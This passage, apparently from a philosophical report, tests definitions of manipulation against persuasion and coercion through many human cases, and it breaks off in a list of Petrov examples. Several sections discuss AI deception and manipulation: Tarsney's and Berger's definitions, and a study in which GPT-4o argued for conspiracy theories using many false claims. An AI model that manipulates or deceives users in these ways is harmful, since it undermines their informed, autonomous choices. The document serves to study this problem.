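# Defining manipulation by how it works, and telling it apart from persuasion

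## What are manipulation, persuasion and coercion, and what could define them?

Manipulation is a way of influencing people, through means such as guilt trips, nagging, flattery and half-truths. Calling an act manipulative usually implies criticism of the person who did it. Philosophers mostly place manipulation between rational persuasion, in which one person gives another reasons, and coercion, in which one person forces or threatens another. They disagree about what distinguishes it from either.

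Influence is a broader notion than manipulation, persuasion or coercion. An influencer tries to change what another person, the target, thinks, feels or does. A colleague who mentions that the Friday train is always packed, hoping that you will travel with her on Thursday, is influencing you, and nobody would object. The question is which influences count as manipulation.

Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, traces the psychological sense of the English word "manipulation" back only to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s. Philosophers took up the question partly because of medical ethics. Most medical ethicists think that manipulation undermines a patient's consent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports that they agree far less about which influences are manipulative. There are similar arguments about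 advertising, political campaigning and nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding any option.

### The neighbours, and what they leave over

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, gives examples of persuasion and coercion. Rick, a charity worker, asks Valerie for a donation and sets out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. This is rational persuasion, because he offers reasons or evidence that she can weigh and reject. Cody also wants Valerie's money, and tells her to choose between it and her life. She still makes a choice of sorts when she hands over her purse, but this is coercion, which is influence by force or by a threat that makes the alternatives unacceptable.

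Deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. The obvious way to do this is to lie, which Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines as asserting what you do not believe so that someone else will believe it. A true statement can also deceive. In an example of Cohen's, a caller asks whether Nicky is at home and is told, truthfully, that she is not home on Wednesdays. It is not Wednesday, but the speaker knows that the caller thinks it is.

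Manipulation and deception overlap a great deal (the answer about Nicky looks like both), but each seems possible without the other. Todd adapts a case in which a man at a fork in the road sends travellers to Minsk when they ask the way to Pinsk, because he earns a dollar for every car that ends up in Minsk. The travellers will feel duped, but Todd doubts that they will feel manipulated, and he suspects that this is because the trick needs no special knowledge of them. Cohen describes the reverse. You need help from a colleague who you know goes out of her way for anyone who flatters her, so you praise her at every opportunity, always for things you really do admire. This looks like manipulation even though you have communicated nothing false.

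People tend to describe manipulation by what it is not, namely coercion or rational persuasion. This description goes back at least to Joel Rudinow's 1978 paper, and it is appealing because manipulation takes so many forms. Cohen's catalogue includes leading questions, code words, charm offensives, wearing someone down, keeping someone in the dark and making it awkward to refuse. It is easier to see that none of these is coercion or rational persuasion than to say what they have in common.

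The slogan is a poor definition, though. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out that it can be no clearer than the notions of coercion and persuasion it depends on, and that neither is well understood as a type of influence. Much of the large literature on coercion is about how far we should blame people for what they do under it, rather than what kind of influence it is. The slogan also counts too much as manipulation. Suppose you smile at a clerk, hoping for better service. Your smile is neither an argument nor a threat, but most people wouldn't call it manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone who adds that manipulation is always wrong has to condemn every influence except rational persuasion. A definition needs some positive feature that manipulation has and other kinds of influence lack.

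### Process, outcome and intention

The feature that defines manipulation could lie in the process, or how the influence works on the target. Philosophers who take this view disagree about which kind of process counts. Some of their proposals are influence that bypasses reason, stays hidden, induces mistakes or shows indifference to reasons. The feature could also lie in the outcome, such as harm to the target, a false belief, or a choice she would not otherwise have made. Or it could lie in the influencer's intentions or his attitude towards the target.

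Judging influence by its process and judging it by its result can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Suppose you highlight the main ideas in a text so that a friend can follow it more easily. You have influenced her through presentation rather than new information, which might look suspicious on some accounts of the process, but she understands the text better as a result. Cohen, who uses this example, agrees that it is not manipulation. He also thinks that a good result does not always rule out manipulation. Someone who has done wrong should perhaps feel guilty, but another person can still be manipulative in rubbing it in.

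Jongepier and Klenk separate two claims about intention. The general requirement is that a manipulator must be an agent acting intentionally, and the specific one is that he must have an intention with a particular content. The way we talk gives the general requirement some support. In an example they borrow from Marcia Baron, it sounds very odd to apologise for manipulating someone and add that you did not realise you were doing it. But the general requirement cannot distinguish manipulation from coercion, since muggers act intentionally too. Only a specific intention could distinguish them. Noggle proposed in 1996 that the manipulator intends to move the target's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what he himself takes to be ideal for them.

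Accounts that define manipulation by a specific intention have trouble with people who don't realize what they are doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. The gifts make them feel guilty. Joan is plausibly manipulating them, but it is equally plausible that she doesn't consciously intend to make anyone feel guilty. One could reply that her intention is unconscious, or that she isn't manipulating anyone. Baron takes a middle position, on which it is enough that someone aims to get her way and is reckless about how she does it.

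Jongepier and Klenk sort theories a little differently, into outcome views, process views and norm views. On a norm view, manipulation breaks some rule about how people should think or how they should influence one another. Jongepier and Klenk admit that the line between norm views and outcome views is subtle, because a broken norm may itself be an outcome. Theories differ on who breaks the norm. Noggle holds that the manipulator tries to get the target to break one, for instance by believing something false, whereas Moti Gorin and Michael Klenk hold that the manipulator himself breaks a norm of proper influence.

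The verbs are also ambiguous about whether the attempt succeeded. Worthington's *What is Persuasion?* follows the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe in treating "persuade" as implying success, since "I tried to persuade her, but I failed" makes sense and "I persuaded her, but I failed" does not. The textbook chapter *Persuasion* instead bases its definition on intention, so it includes attempts that fail. "Manipulate" is ambiguous in the same way. "He manipulated her into selling" implies that she sold, but we can call a man manipulative even if he hasn't succeeded in manipulating anyone.

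Philosophers have not settled on one sense of "manipulation" either. Rudinow analysed what it is to attempt to manipulate someone, and Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt. Gorin's definition, as Cohen quotes it, requires that one person actually influence another. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill uses "manipulation" for both attempts and successes for brevity.

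Whether "manipulation" refers to an attempt or a success limits what a definition can appeal to. A failed attempt does not produce the outcome the influencer wanted, so a definition of the attempt can mention only the outcome he was aiming at, which is a fact about his intention. The meaning of "process" also depends on which one is being defined. If a father tries to guilt-trip his daughter and she feels no guilt, he has used a guilt trip as his means, but guilt has not moved her. "Process" therefore has to refer to the means he chose when we define the attempt, and to whatever actually changed her mind when we define the success. A process definition identifies manipulation by how the influence works, whether or not it succeeds or does harm, so it has to cover the father who fails as well as the father who succeeds.

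### Two questions to keep apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the identification question, which asks which influences are manipulative, from the evaluation question, which asks when and why manipulation is wrong. This section has so far addressed only the first. The encyclopedia's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* makes the same distinction for its subject and discusses only definitions.

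Few philosophers want to define manipulation as wrongful influence, which would merge the question of what it is with the question of whether it is wrong. Consider an interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's emotions to learn where she has hidden a bomb. He seems to be manipulating her, and seems justified in doing so. Jongepier and Klenk report a milder case from Allen Wood, in which a politician silences a heckler by skilful manipulation when he could have had security throw the man out. Wood also notes that we use the word to explain things. Answering the question "What is wrong with social media?" by saying that it is manipulative seems informative, but would be much less so if "manipulative" only meant "influencing people wrongly".

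In practice, it is hard to keep the definition of manipulation separate from moral judgement. Todd assumes that a good account should leave out influences we rightly find unproblematic, such as wearing cologne on a date. That makes moral judgement part of the test for a definition. We cannot tell from intuitions about cases whether people refuse to call the cologne manipulative because it works differently from manipulation, or because they see no harm in it and the word sounds too harsh.

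This report is about everyday manipulation, the kind that parents, salesmen and friends engage in. A definition of it does not have to cover what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation, the wholesale reprogramming of a mind, which comes up in debates about free will. Philosophers imagine neuroscientists who put a chip in a man's brain and install whatever desires they like, then ask whether he could be acting freely, and whether the rest of us would be any freer if earlier causes fixed everything we do. Todd remarks that the neuroscientists manipulate the man as an engineer manipulates the controls of a machine, and that it would be odd to complain that they were being manipulative, since they have no personal relationship with him.

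### Cases for testing a definition

Most work on manipulation proceeds by trying definitions out on cases. Four that people commonly count as manipulation are these:

- **A guilt trip.** Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father, who thinks she should save her money, spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she cancels. The case is Barnhill's.
- **Nagging.** A teenager goes on asking for a new phone until a parent gives in.
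- **Flattery.** In a fictional scene, also Barnhill's, Dick Cheney wins George W. Bush over to some doubtful policies by telling him he is the kind of man who makes the tough decisions others are afraid to make.
- **A misleading truth.** A charity collects for a good cause and does not mention that a very high share of the donations goes on overheads, including large salaries. This is one of the cases with which Noggle opens.

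A definition should also leave some things out:

- **An honest warning.** Someone tells drivers bound for Pinsk that an accident has closed the road, and it has.
- **Dressing well for an interview.** A good suit is poor evidence of what its wearer is like from day to day, and he wears it to make an impression all the same. Cohen says that we would normally just call this dressing appropriately.

These verdicts are open to dispute. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes a disagreement over open influence, which includes nagging and most guilt trips. Noggle, Barnhill, Gorin and Klenk accept that open influence can be manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum would class it as persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or as coercion. Jongepier and Klenk worry more broadly that the intuitions behind the verdicts may be peculiar to philosophers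 from rich Western societies. A definition that conflicts with one of these verdicts could still be right, but anyone who defends it needs to explain why the rest of us were misled.

The name of a tactic doesn't settle whether it is manipulation either. Barnhill pairs the story of Janice's cancelled holiday with one in which Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father again spends a weekend on the subject, telling her that what she did was wrong and that she should give the money back. She feels very guilty and returns it. Barnhill does not count this as manipulation, so a definition has to distinguish the two cases even though both involve the father, the weekend and the guilt.

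An invented case makes it easier to compare one means with another. A patient has a condition that doctors can treat with an operation or with tablets. Both treatments are reasonable and both are on offer. Her doctor wants her to have the operation, and he could go about it in several ways:

- **Evidence.** He shows her how patients have done on each treatment and explains why he prefers surgery.
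- **A false statistic.** He tells her that the tablets fail far more often than they do.
- **Guilt.** He dwells on how much her family has already gone through, and on how selfish it would be to drag things out.
- **A threat.** He says that if she chooses the tablets he will stop treating her altogether, in a place where she has no other doctor.
- **Withdrawal.** He has the clinic stop supplying the tablets, so that only the operation remains.

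The evidence is rational persuasion and the threat, given her situation, is coercion. The false statistic is certainly deception. Noggle would also call it manipulation, since he counts every lie, while Cohen thinks a plain lie can fall short of manipulation because telling one doesn't require understanding the other person's mind. The guilt resembles an example in one of the earliest philosophical discussions of manipulation, by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King in 1986, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. She is not convinced that she needs it but takes it to get along with him, and they class this as manipulation.

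Withdrawing the tablets is harder to classify. The doctor has not argued with his patient, lied to her or played on her feelings, and he may not even have spoken to her. Yet she may sign the same consent form she would have signed if he had shown her the evidence.

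## Can manipulation be recognised by its results?

All five of the doctor's methods can end with the same patient having the same operation, so a definition of manipulation based on outcomes can't rely on her choice alone. It must compare that choice with a standard, and the main candidates are her interests, her wishes, her autonomy, and what she would endorse if she knew more and had time to think.

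Some manipulation benefits its target, and some attempts at manipulation fail, so a definition that requires a bad result may exclude both. If a bad result is all the definition requires, it may also count honest advice that turns out badly as manipulation.

### Costs and benefits

Linguists have tried the simplest test, comparing how the speaker and the hearer fare. Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025), in *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts*, define persuasion as communication that benefits the speaker and either benefits the hearer or leaves her no worse off. They call communication manipulative when it benefits only the speaker and leaves the hearer worse off. They credit this approach to the linguist Anne Reboul, but her own definition doesn't require the hearer to end up worse off. In *Truthfully Misleading* (2021), she writes that a speaker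 manipulates when he benefits by getting the hearer, through communication, to do or believe something she otherwise wouldn't.

The disagreement creates a problem for definitions of manipulation based on who benefits and who is harmed. If manipulation need not leave the hearer worse off, honest persuasion can count as manipulation. For example, a plumber might truthfully tell you that your boiler is leaking, and you might then pay the plumber to replace it. The plumber has benefited by getting you to do something you would not otherwise have done. But if manipulation must leave the hearer worse off, the definition excludes manipulating people for their own good.

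People do seem to manipulate others in order to help them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Suppose he is a friend, and he makes her feel guilty about the trouble everyone took to help her leave. He is manipulating her, and she is better off for it. Gorin's *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* gives another example. Mildred has dementia and probably an infection, and her son Nathaniel cannot persuade her to go to hospital. She often mistakes him for his dead father, whose advice she would follow. Nathaniel waits until she makes the mistake again, plays along and asks her to go, and she agrees.

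Gorin also explains why manipulation so often does harm even though it doesn't have to. People usually turn to manipulation when they expect other methods to fail. One common reason those methods would fail is that the influencer wants something bad for the target, so he has no good reasons to give her.

The definition also wrongly counts some honest advice as manipulation. Suppose a colleague recommends a pension fund after checking it carefully, and he collects a small fee when you join. Then the fund collapses. He gained and you lost, but he didn't manipulate you. A defender of the definition could count expected losses instead of actual ones, which would clear the colleague if the fund was a good bet at the time. But the definition would still miss Irving's manipulation of Tonya, because anyone would have expected his tactic to do her good.

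Another way to save the definition is to widen the notion of harm. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses the term "process harm" for the harm deception does when it bypasses people's rational decision-making. If we count process harm, Irving harms Tonya even while he helps her. Gorin thinks it implausible to stipulate that manipulating someone always harms her. Even if we accept that stipulation, we would have to know how Irving's influence worked before we could tell whether it had harmed Tonya, so the definition would no longer identify manipulation by its results.

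Garassino and colleagues also look at means when they apply their own definition. They search for loaded presuppositions, which are claims that a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting. For example, when the Italian politician Giorgia Meloni promises to smash "the Euromonster", she takes it for granted that there is one. The researchers call such presuppositions "potentially manipulative" because listeners tend to examine them less closely. They apply this label without measuring whether the speech harms its audience.

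### Deception against the target's will

We often object to an influence because it goes against what we want, even when it is good for us. The political theorist Robert Goodin made this part of a test for manipulation in his 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He asks whether the interference is deceptive and whether it is "contrary to the putative will of those subject to it", meaning against what we would presume they want.

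This is only partly an outcome definition, since deception is a means as well as a result. It rightly excludes the colleague with the pension fund, because he deceived nobody. It also covers the doctor who invents a statistic to steer his patient away from the tablets she would prefer.

But manipulation doesn't always involve deception. Gorin describes two colleagues competing for a promotion, one of whom is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and talks up the pleasures of being drunk, and he is open about his aim. She relapses after a stressful event and he gets the job. Goodin could broaden "deception" to include hidden motives, which would cover an employee who praises his boss only to get into her good graces, but it still wouldn't cover the rival, because he didn't hide his motive.

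Manipulation also doesn't always go against the target's will. Patricia Greenspan describes a teacher who feigns uncritical enthusiasm for her field and ignores problems with it that might deter a beginner. Her students might share her aim if they understood the full situation, but explaining it at the start would spoil the effect. In Tonya's case, it isn't clear which desire counts as her will. Irving's guilt trip opposes her desire to go back tonight, but helps her stay away, which is what she wants on reflection.

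### Loss of autonomy

Perhaps manipulation takes away some of the target's autonomy, meaning her capacity to govern her own life. This would explain why a patient's consent seems worth less if her doctor manipulated her into giving it.

Gorin argues that manipulation can leave autonomy intact on any plausible theory of autonomy. On some theories, a person acts autonomously only if her desires agree with one another. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't therefore does not act autonomously when she smokes. A manipulator could get her to smoke by strengthening her craving, but he could also change her wish until she is happy to crave cigarettes. Her desires would then agree, and she would smoke autonomously.

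Other theories are based on how a desire developed. John Christman's theory requires, roughly, that the person did not resist this development, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it, and that nothing inhibited her reflection. This excludes brainwashing. Gorin replies that whether she resists depends on her other attitudes, which a manipulator may also have shaped. Christman's conditions also don't exclude influence by someone who merely controls which options she sees first.

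Gorin supports this with a case in which Jacques believes that life is worth living only if God exists. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments against God's existence, hoping that Jacques will kill himself. Jacques reflects on the arguments, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin concludes that James manipulated Jacques and that Jacques acted autonomously. One can agree that Jacques acted autonomously but doubt that James manipulated him, since James influenced him only by giving him arguments that he could weigh and reject.

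Tonya's case is more ordinary and harder to dismiss. Irving's tactic helps her keep to a decision she made autonomously. A defender of the autonomy view could say that Irving reduces her autonomy for the moment and increases it overall. But it is hard to say what she loses then, except that she reached tonight's decision in the wrong way.

Sarah Buss made a more general case against the autonomy view in 2005. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she points out that manipulation usually leaves the target's power to choose intact, and even relies on it. The doctor who makes his patient feel guilty, for example, needs her to sign the form herself. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse to be manipulated. She argues that manipulation and deception are common, and often benign or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which often involves,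 and may require, a good deal of behaviour that we could fairly call manipulative. She concludes that our duty not to manipulate or deceive has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy".

One reply is that autonomy requires more than the ability to choose. If you give me false information, I can still choose, and my values are still my own, but I am less able to achieve the goals I have set myself. Someone who accepts this can also grant that autonomous people would welcome the manipulation involved in courtship, and say that this kind isn't wrong.

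In another reply, Greenspan imagines a colleague who always raises serious administrative matters just before your class, looking agitated, so that you will agree in a hurry. Once you catch on, you treat his agitation as a reason to take your time. You still choose freely, and you may choose well. But Greenspan thinks he violates your autonomy, because he distracts you while you deliberate.

Both replies seem reasonable, but they support a process definition more than an outcome definition. Buss is right that the guilty patient can still choose the tablets. If she has lost some autonomy anyway, the loss must be in how she makes up her mind. In the case of the agitated colleague, too, any loss could only be found in how the decision is made.

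### What the target would endorse

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, gives the most carefully worked out of these definitions. He calls a statement manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the behaviour of the person addressed "further away from the behavior that she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions". Conditions are semi-ideal if she has been presented with all the available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to think, given the choice's difficulty. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet.

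The conditions are only *semi*-ideal because Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions from what she reads. He wants to be able to put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they say. If he appealed to a perfectly rational version of her, somebody would have to decide what perfect rationality requires, and that decision would probably reflect their own values.

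Suppose a woman would choose option *O* if nobody said anything to her, but a statement tends to make her choose *O′* instead. The statement is manipulative if, under semi-ideal conditions, she would judge *O′* worse than *O* for someone in her actual circumstances. Tarsney asks what she would endorse rather than what she would do, because these can differ. For example, a person who knows too little ought to find out more before acting, but her fully informed counterpart has no need to.

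Tarsney designed the definition for AI systems, which he thinks we should hold to stricter standards than people, and he is willing to use "manipulative" more broadly than we ordinarily do. An odd result in a human case is therefore not a problem for his purposes, but it matters if we want to know whether this kind of definition could work for manipulation in general.

The definition works well in cases of bad luck. If nothing on the public record suggested that the pension fund would collapse, you would have endorsed joining it, so your colleague's advice wasn't manipulative. But suppose a published report had raised doubts about the fund and he had honestly missed it. His advice may well have moved you away from what you would have endorsed, and so count as manipulative, although we would ordinarily call him careless or mistaken. Tarsney would accept this result for an AI system, because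 a system that leads people astray is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, raises a related objection to Tarsney's definition of deception, which has the same structure but concerns beliefs instead of choices. Berger argues that such definitions fail to capture what people mean by strategic deception and include simpler, less dangerous behaviour. He would require the deceiver to have something like a desire for the target to believe a falsehood, and something like a belief that the deceiver's own behaviour will bring this about. Under a similar requirement for manipulation, the colleague would not count as manipulating. Failed attempts would still be excluded, since Berger also requires that the deceiver actually cause the false belief or prevent a true one.

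Tarsney's account can cover some failed attempts, because a statement can *tend* to mislead even if it doesn't succeed on a particular occasion. But some attempts have no such tendency. Greenspan's colleague now makes you more careful, so his agitation tends to move you towards the choice you would endorse. In one of Noggle's opening cases, Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Noggle counts this as manipulative action even though it fails. It is doubtful that the reminder had any tendency to move this listener, and if we ask instead how it would affect most hungry people, we are no longer talking about the person addressed.

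Tonya is the clearest counterexample. With all the information and time to think, she would endorse staying away from her partner, so by Tarsney's definition nothing Irving says to keep her away can be manipulative with respect to that choice. If Irving lied to her, Tarsney could still call the lie deceptive, but a guilt trip that gave her no false beliefs would be neither manipulative nor deceptive by his definitions. Tarsney rejects objective standards partly because they might allow an AI system to manipulate people for their own good. His alternative protects someone who, on reflection, doesn't care about her health from a system that would push her to exercise, but it doesn't protect someone who does care and keeps putting exercise off.

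### What results can explain, and what is left

Outcome definitions still have the advantage of explaining many of victims' complaints. Janice has a grievance against her father partly because she lost her holiday in Brazil, and the woman who relapsed lost a promotion and her sobriety.

Outcome definitions also don't require us to know what the influencer was thinking, or whether he was thinking anything. Greenspan gives the example of someone who approves of women mainly when they take supportive roles, and who doesn't notice the pattern or its influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different versions of a website and keeps the ones that sell most. It could end up using methods that we would call manipulative if a salesman had chosen them. An outcome definition can cover both cases without attributing an intention to anyone. Tarsney proposes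 testing an AI system by comparing what people choose before and after hearing from it with what they endorse in conditions as close to semi-ideal as possible, though he admits that this would take thousands of hours for a single model.

People can have a complaint about being manipulated even when it does them no harm. Greenspan discusses the scene in which Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence until his friends pay to do it for him. The trick doesn't harm them, and they might well laugh it off. Where more is at stake, she thinks it would be reasonable to resent the mere fact that someone has set up your choice to serve his own end. Cohen gives an everyday example of harmless manipulation, in which a parent tells a small girl that dressing faster than her father or mother will prove she is "truly a grown up".

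A process definition has to explain what Tom does to his friends that he wouldn't do by asking for help, what the agitated colleague is still doing once his trick has stopped working, and what is manipulative about Irving's kindness. Suppose Tonya's partner uses a guilt trip too. He wants her to come back, so he reminds her of everything he gave up for her. The results would be very different, but both men seem to be manipulating her. If they are, their methods must share something that makes them manipulative. That can't be guilt alone, since Janice's father used guilt over the embezzled money without manipulating her.

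## Is making a choice more likely enough?

Irving wants the opposite of what Tonya's partner wants, but each man's guilt trip makes Tonya more likely to do what he wants. Perhaps manipulating someone is just making her more likely to choose what you want. This wouldn't strictly be a process definition, because a change in likelihood is an effect, but we could at least measure that effect.

### Dahl's measure of power

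In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1957) works out how to measure power. He starts from the idea that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get her to do something she would not otherwise do. If Dahl stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right, they will all do so, but he has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who makes the traffic turn off at a junction where most of it usually goes straight does have power over the drivers.

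To turn this into a number, he takes the probability that the target does something given the influencer's act (*p*₁) and subtracts the probability that she does it without that act (*p*₂):

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

The *M* comes from *Macht*, the German word for power. It measures the probability shift, or how much an influence changes the target's chance of choosing a given option. In one of Dahl's examples, a student called Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request leaves the chance at one in a hundred, *M* is 0. If a threat to fail him raises it to 99 in a hundred, *M* is 0.98. In another example, a President's television appeal raises the chance that the Senate will vote for higher taxes from 0.1 to 0.4, so *M* is 0.3.

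We couldn't tell from the two numbers that Jones faces a threat and the Senate faces a public appeal. Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics* that this definition of power covers physical force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion. That is a problem for anyone who wants to define manipulation by the amount of power, though not for Dahl, who lists the means and the amount separately in a full description of power.

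Suppose the patient from the first section has a 0.3 chance of choosing the operation if her doctor says nothing. He might raise it by the same 0.25, to 0.55, whether he shows her the evidence, invents a statistic, makes her feel guilty or threatens to stop treating her.

The same thing happens with real people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue either for it or against it. The study measured belief rather than choice, but the comparison is much the same. With a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had virtually no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. With the standard version, the figures were 11.9 and 12.9. The difference between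 the rise and the fall was not statistically significant for either version. But the standard chatbot used very different means in the two cases. Of its checkable claims for the theories, 22.8% were false, compared with 4.5% of those against them.

Honesty did affect how far the chatbot could move people. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief in the theories by about 11 points but raised it by only about 4.6, which makes sense given that most of them were false. But you couldn't tell just from a 12-point change in someone's belief whether the chatbot had lied to her.

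Someone can also manipulate a person without making the intended choice more likely. Dahl allows *M* to be negative, and imagines a son who would have stayed home on Saturday morning but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. A guilt trip could backfire in the same way and still be an attempt at manipulation. A guilt trip could also succeed while *M* is zero. Suppose the patient gives in to her doctor's guilt trip tonight, but would otherwise have read a leaflet in the morning and chosen the operation on her own. His guilt trip moved her, although it made no difference to which treatment she had.

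A raised probability could still be one part of a definition. Noggle describes a 1981 definition by the political theorist Alan Ware, in which the influencer restricts or "structures" the target's alternatives so that she is more likely to choose as he wishes. Ware adds three other conditions. The influence must actually change what she values, what she chooses or her reasons; she must either not know or not understand how he is affecting her choices; and a moral agent in his position would normally be responsible for the results. On Noggle's reading, the target's ignorance distinguishes manipulation for Ware, and the raised probability contributes little to the distinction.

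### Whether the choice still depends on preferences

An average may not show which people an influence moves. A finer test comes from a comment on *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, a post by Stuart Armstrong about what we should want from an AI. The commenter thinks of manipulation as steering someone towards a certain kind of action in a way that is robust to their "counterfactual preferences", meaning that they would do it even if they had wanted something else.

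In the commenter's example, you ask an AI to help you choose a pair of shoes, and you end up with blue ones. If you would have bought blue shoes no matter what you wanted at the start, the AI is probably manipulating you. An AI that wasn't manipulating you would increase your knowledge and let your choice depend on your preferences. The example works equally well with a human shop assistant.

We can apply this to the doctor with some invented numbers. Suppose he has two equally large groups of patients, the first mainly wanting a permanent cure and the second mainly wanting to avoid surgery. If he says nothing, patients in the first group choose the operation with probability 0.5 and patients in the second with probability 0.1. He could give both groups honest information, for instance that the operation usually cures the condition for good while the tablets only control it. Or he could pressure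 everyone by telling them that dragging things out would be selfish.

| What the doctor does | Patients who want a permanent cure | Patients who want to avoid surgery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Gives honest information | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Applies pressure | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Both methods raise the probability by 0.25 on average, but they mostly affect different groups. Honest information raises it by 0.45 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, while pressure raises it by 0.05 in the first and 0.45 in the second. We can measure how much the choice depends on preferences by subtracting the second group's probability from the first's. The gap is 0.4 when the doctor says nothing, 0.8 when he informs his patients, and 0 when he pressures them, which means that a pressured patient's preferences don't predict her choice.

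This seems to capture much of what is objectionable about pressure. It also fits how medical researchers think about *preference-sensitive* decisions. *Embedding a Choice Experiment in an Online Decision Aid or Tool* describes these as decisions in which no treatment is demonstrably superior, so patients need to weigh the benefits and risks by their own values. Researchers can measure whether they do. *Clarifying Values*, a review of randomized trials, found that exercises that explicitly help patients work out what matters to them reduced the frequency of choices that went against their values by four percentage points.

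The test is harder to apply to one person, because we see only what the patient chose and have to guess what she would have chosen if she had wanted something else. Another commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a manipulator could avoid detection by interfering with our ability to make such guesses. The first commenter replied that the idea was a current best way of thinking about manipulation and was not meant as a foolproof definition. That is a fair reply, but the test also gives the wrong answer in some cases where we know all the probabilities.

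### True news and well-aimed lies

Suppose the doctor learns that the tablets are toxic and tells all his patients. Both groups now choose the operation with probability 0.95. The gap has disappeared, just as it did under pressure, and nearly all patients have the operation, whichever treatment they first wanted. Yet the doctor has persuaded them honestly, since all he did was give them a very good reason to choose it.

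One reply to the shoe example makes the same point. Its author imagines a would-be manipulator saying, "We only have blue shoes in stock. Take it or leave it," then notes that this could be true and asks how we are supposed to distinguish manipulation from the effects of the truth. If the shop has only blue shoes, everyone who buys a pair there buys blue, and the assistant has merely informed them of this. If there are brown shoes in the back, the same words are false but can still sell the same blue shoes. The author also speculates that people sometimes resist the truth, seemingly irrationally, because they have trouble telling these two situations apart.

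The test can also pass influence it should catch. Suppose the tablets work much better than the doctor would like, so he invents a statistic showing that the condition nearly always comes back in people who take them. Patients who want a permanent cure care about this a lot, and patients who want to avoid surgery care much less. The lie could therefore move the two groups to exactly 0.95 and 0.15, the same as the honest information. Skilled liars often find out what you want and tell you that their option will give it to you.

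An influencer can therefore make people's choices depend more on their preferences simply because it is profitable, without respecting those preferences. Johnson and Myatt (2006), in *On the Simple Economics of Advertising, Marketing, and Product Design*, find that in many settings profit is a U-shaped function of the dispersion of consumers' valuations, or how much buyers differ in what a product is worth to them. In these settings, a seller can sometimes gain by making those valuations more alike and sometimes by making them differ more, whether or not what he tells customers is true.

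A defender of the test could point out that the commenter asked for both an increase in knowledge and a choice that depends on preferences. The false statistic fails the first requirement and the news about toxicity passes it. But then the knowledge requirement decides both cases, and it concerns means. It also isn't quite right, because in Cohen's example the caller who hears that Nicky is not home on Wednesdays learns something true, and the speaker is still misleading him.

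The honest news that the tablets are toxic fails the test if we count only preferences between the operation and the tablets. If we count every preference someone could have, the news passes, but so does nearly every other influence. A patient who wanted to poison herself would still choose the tablets after hearing the news, and a patient who cared nothing for her family would ignore the guilt trip. Even Cody's demand for Valerie's money or her life passes, since she would refuse if she valued her purse more than her life.

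An influence can also change the preferences themselves. Suppose the doctor introduces the second group to former patients who had dreaded surgery and found it easy, and their dread fades. They now choose the operation because they want it. The commenter's test looks at what people wanted to begin with, so it seems to count this as manipulation if nearly everyone ends up choosing surgery. But a test that looked at what they want afterwards wouldn't count it as manipulation if a doctor got the same result through weeks of flattery. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) suggests that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. It describes manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without permission, even if that person is fully aware of it. This would explain the difference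 between the two doctors if the patients had agreed to meet the former patients to see whether their fears were justified, but hadn't agreed to anything like the flattery. We can't tell from the probabilities whether they agreed, because that is a fact about how the doctor changed their preferences.

### Petrov's breakfast

Armstrong's own examples present a harder problem, because in two of them the probabilities are exactly the same. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw satellite warnings that five nuclear missiles were on their way to the Soviet Union. He disobeyed orders and didn't pass the message on, which may well have prevented a nuclear war. Armstrong asks whether Petrov had free will, and considers six versions of the story:

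1. The incident as it happened.
2. The incident while it is still going on, before Petrov has decided.
3. The incident after it is over, when we don't yet know what he decided.
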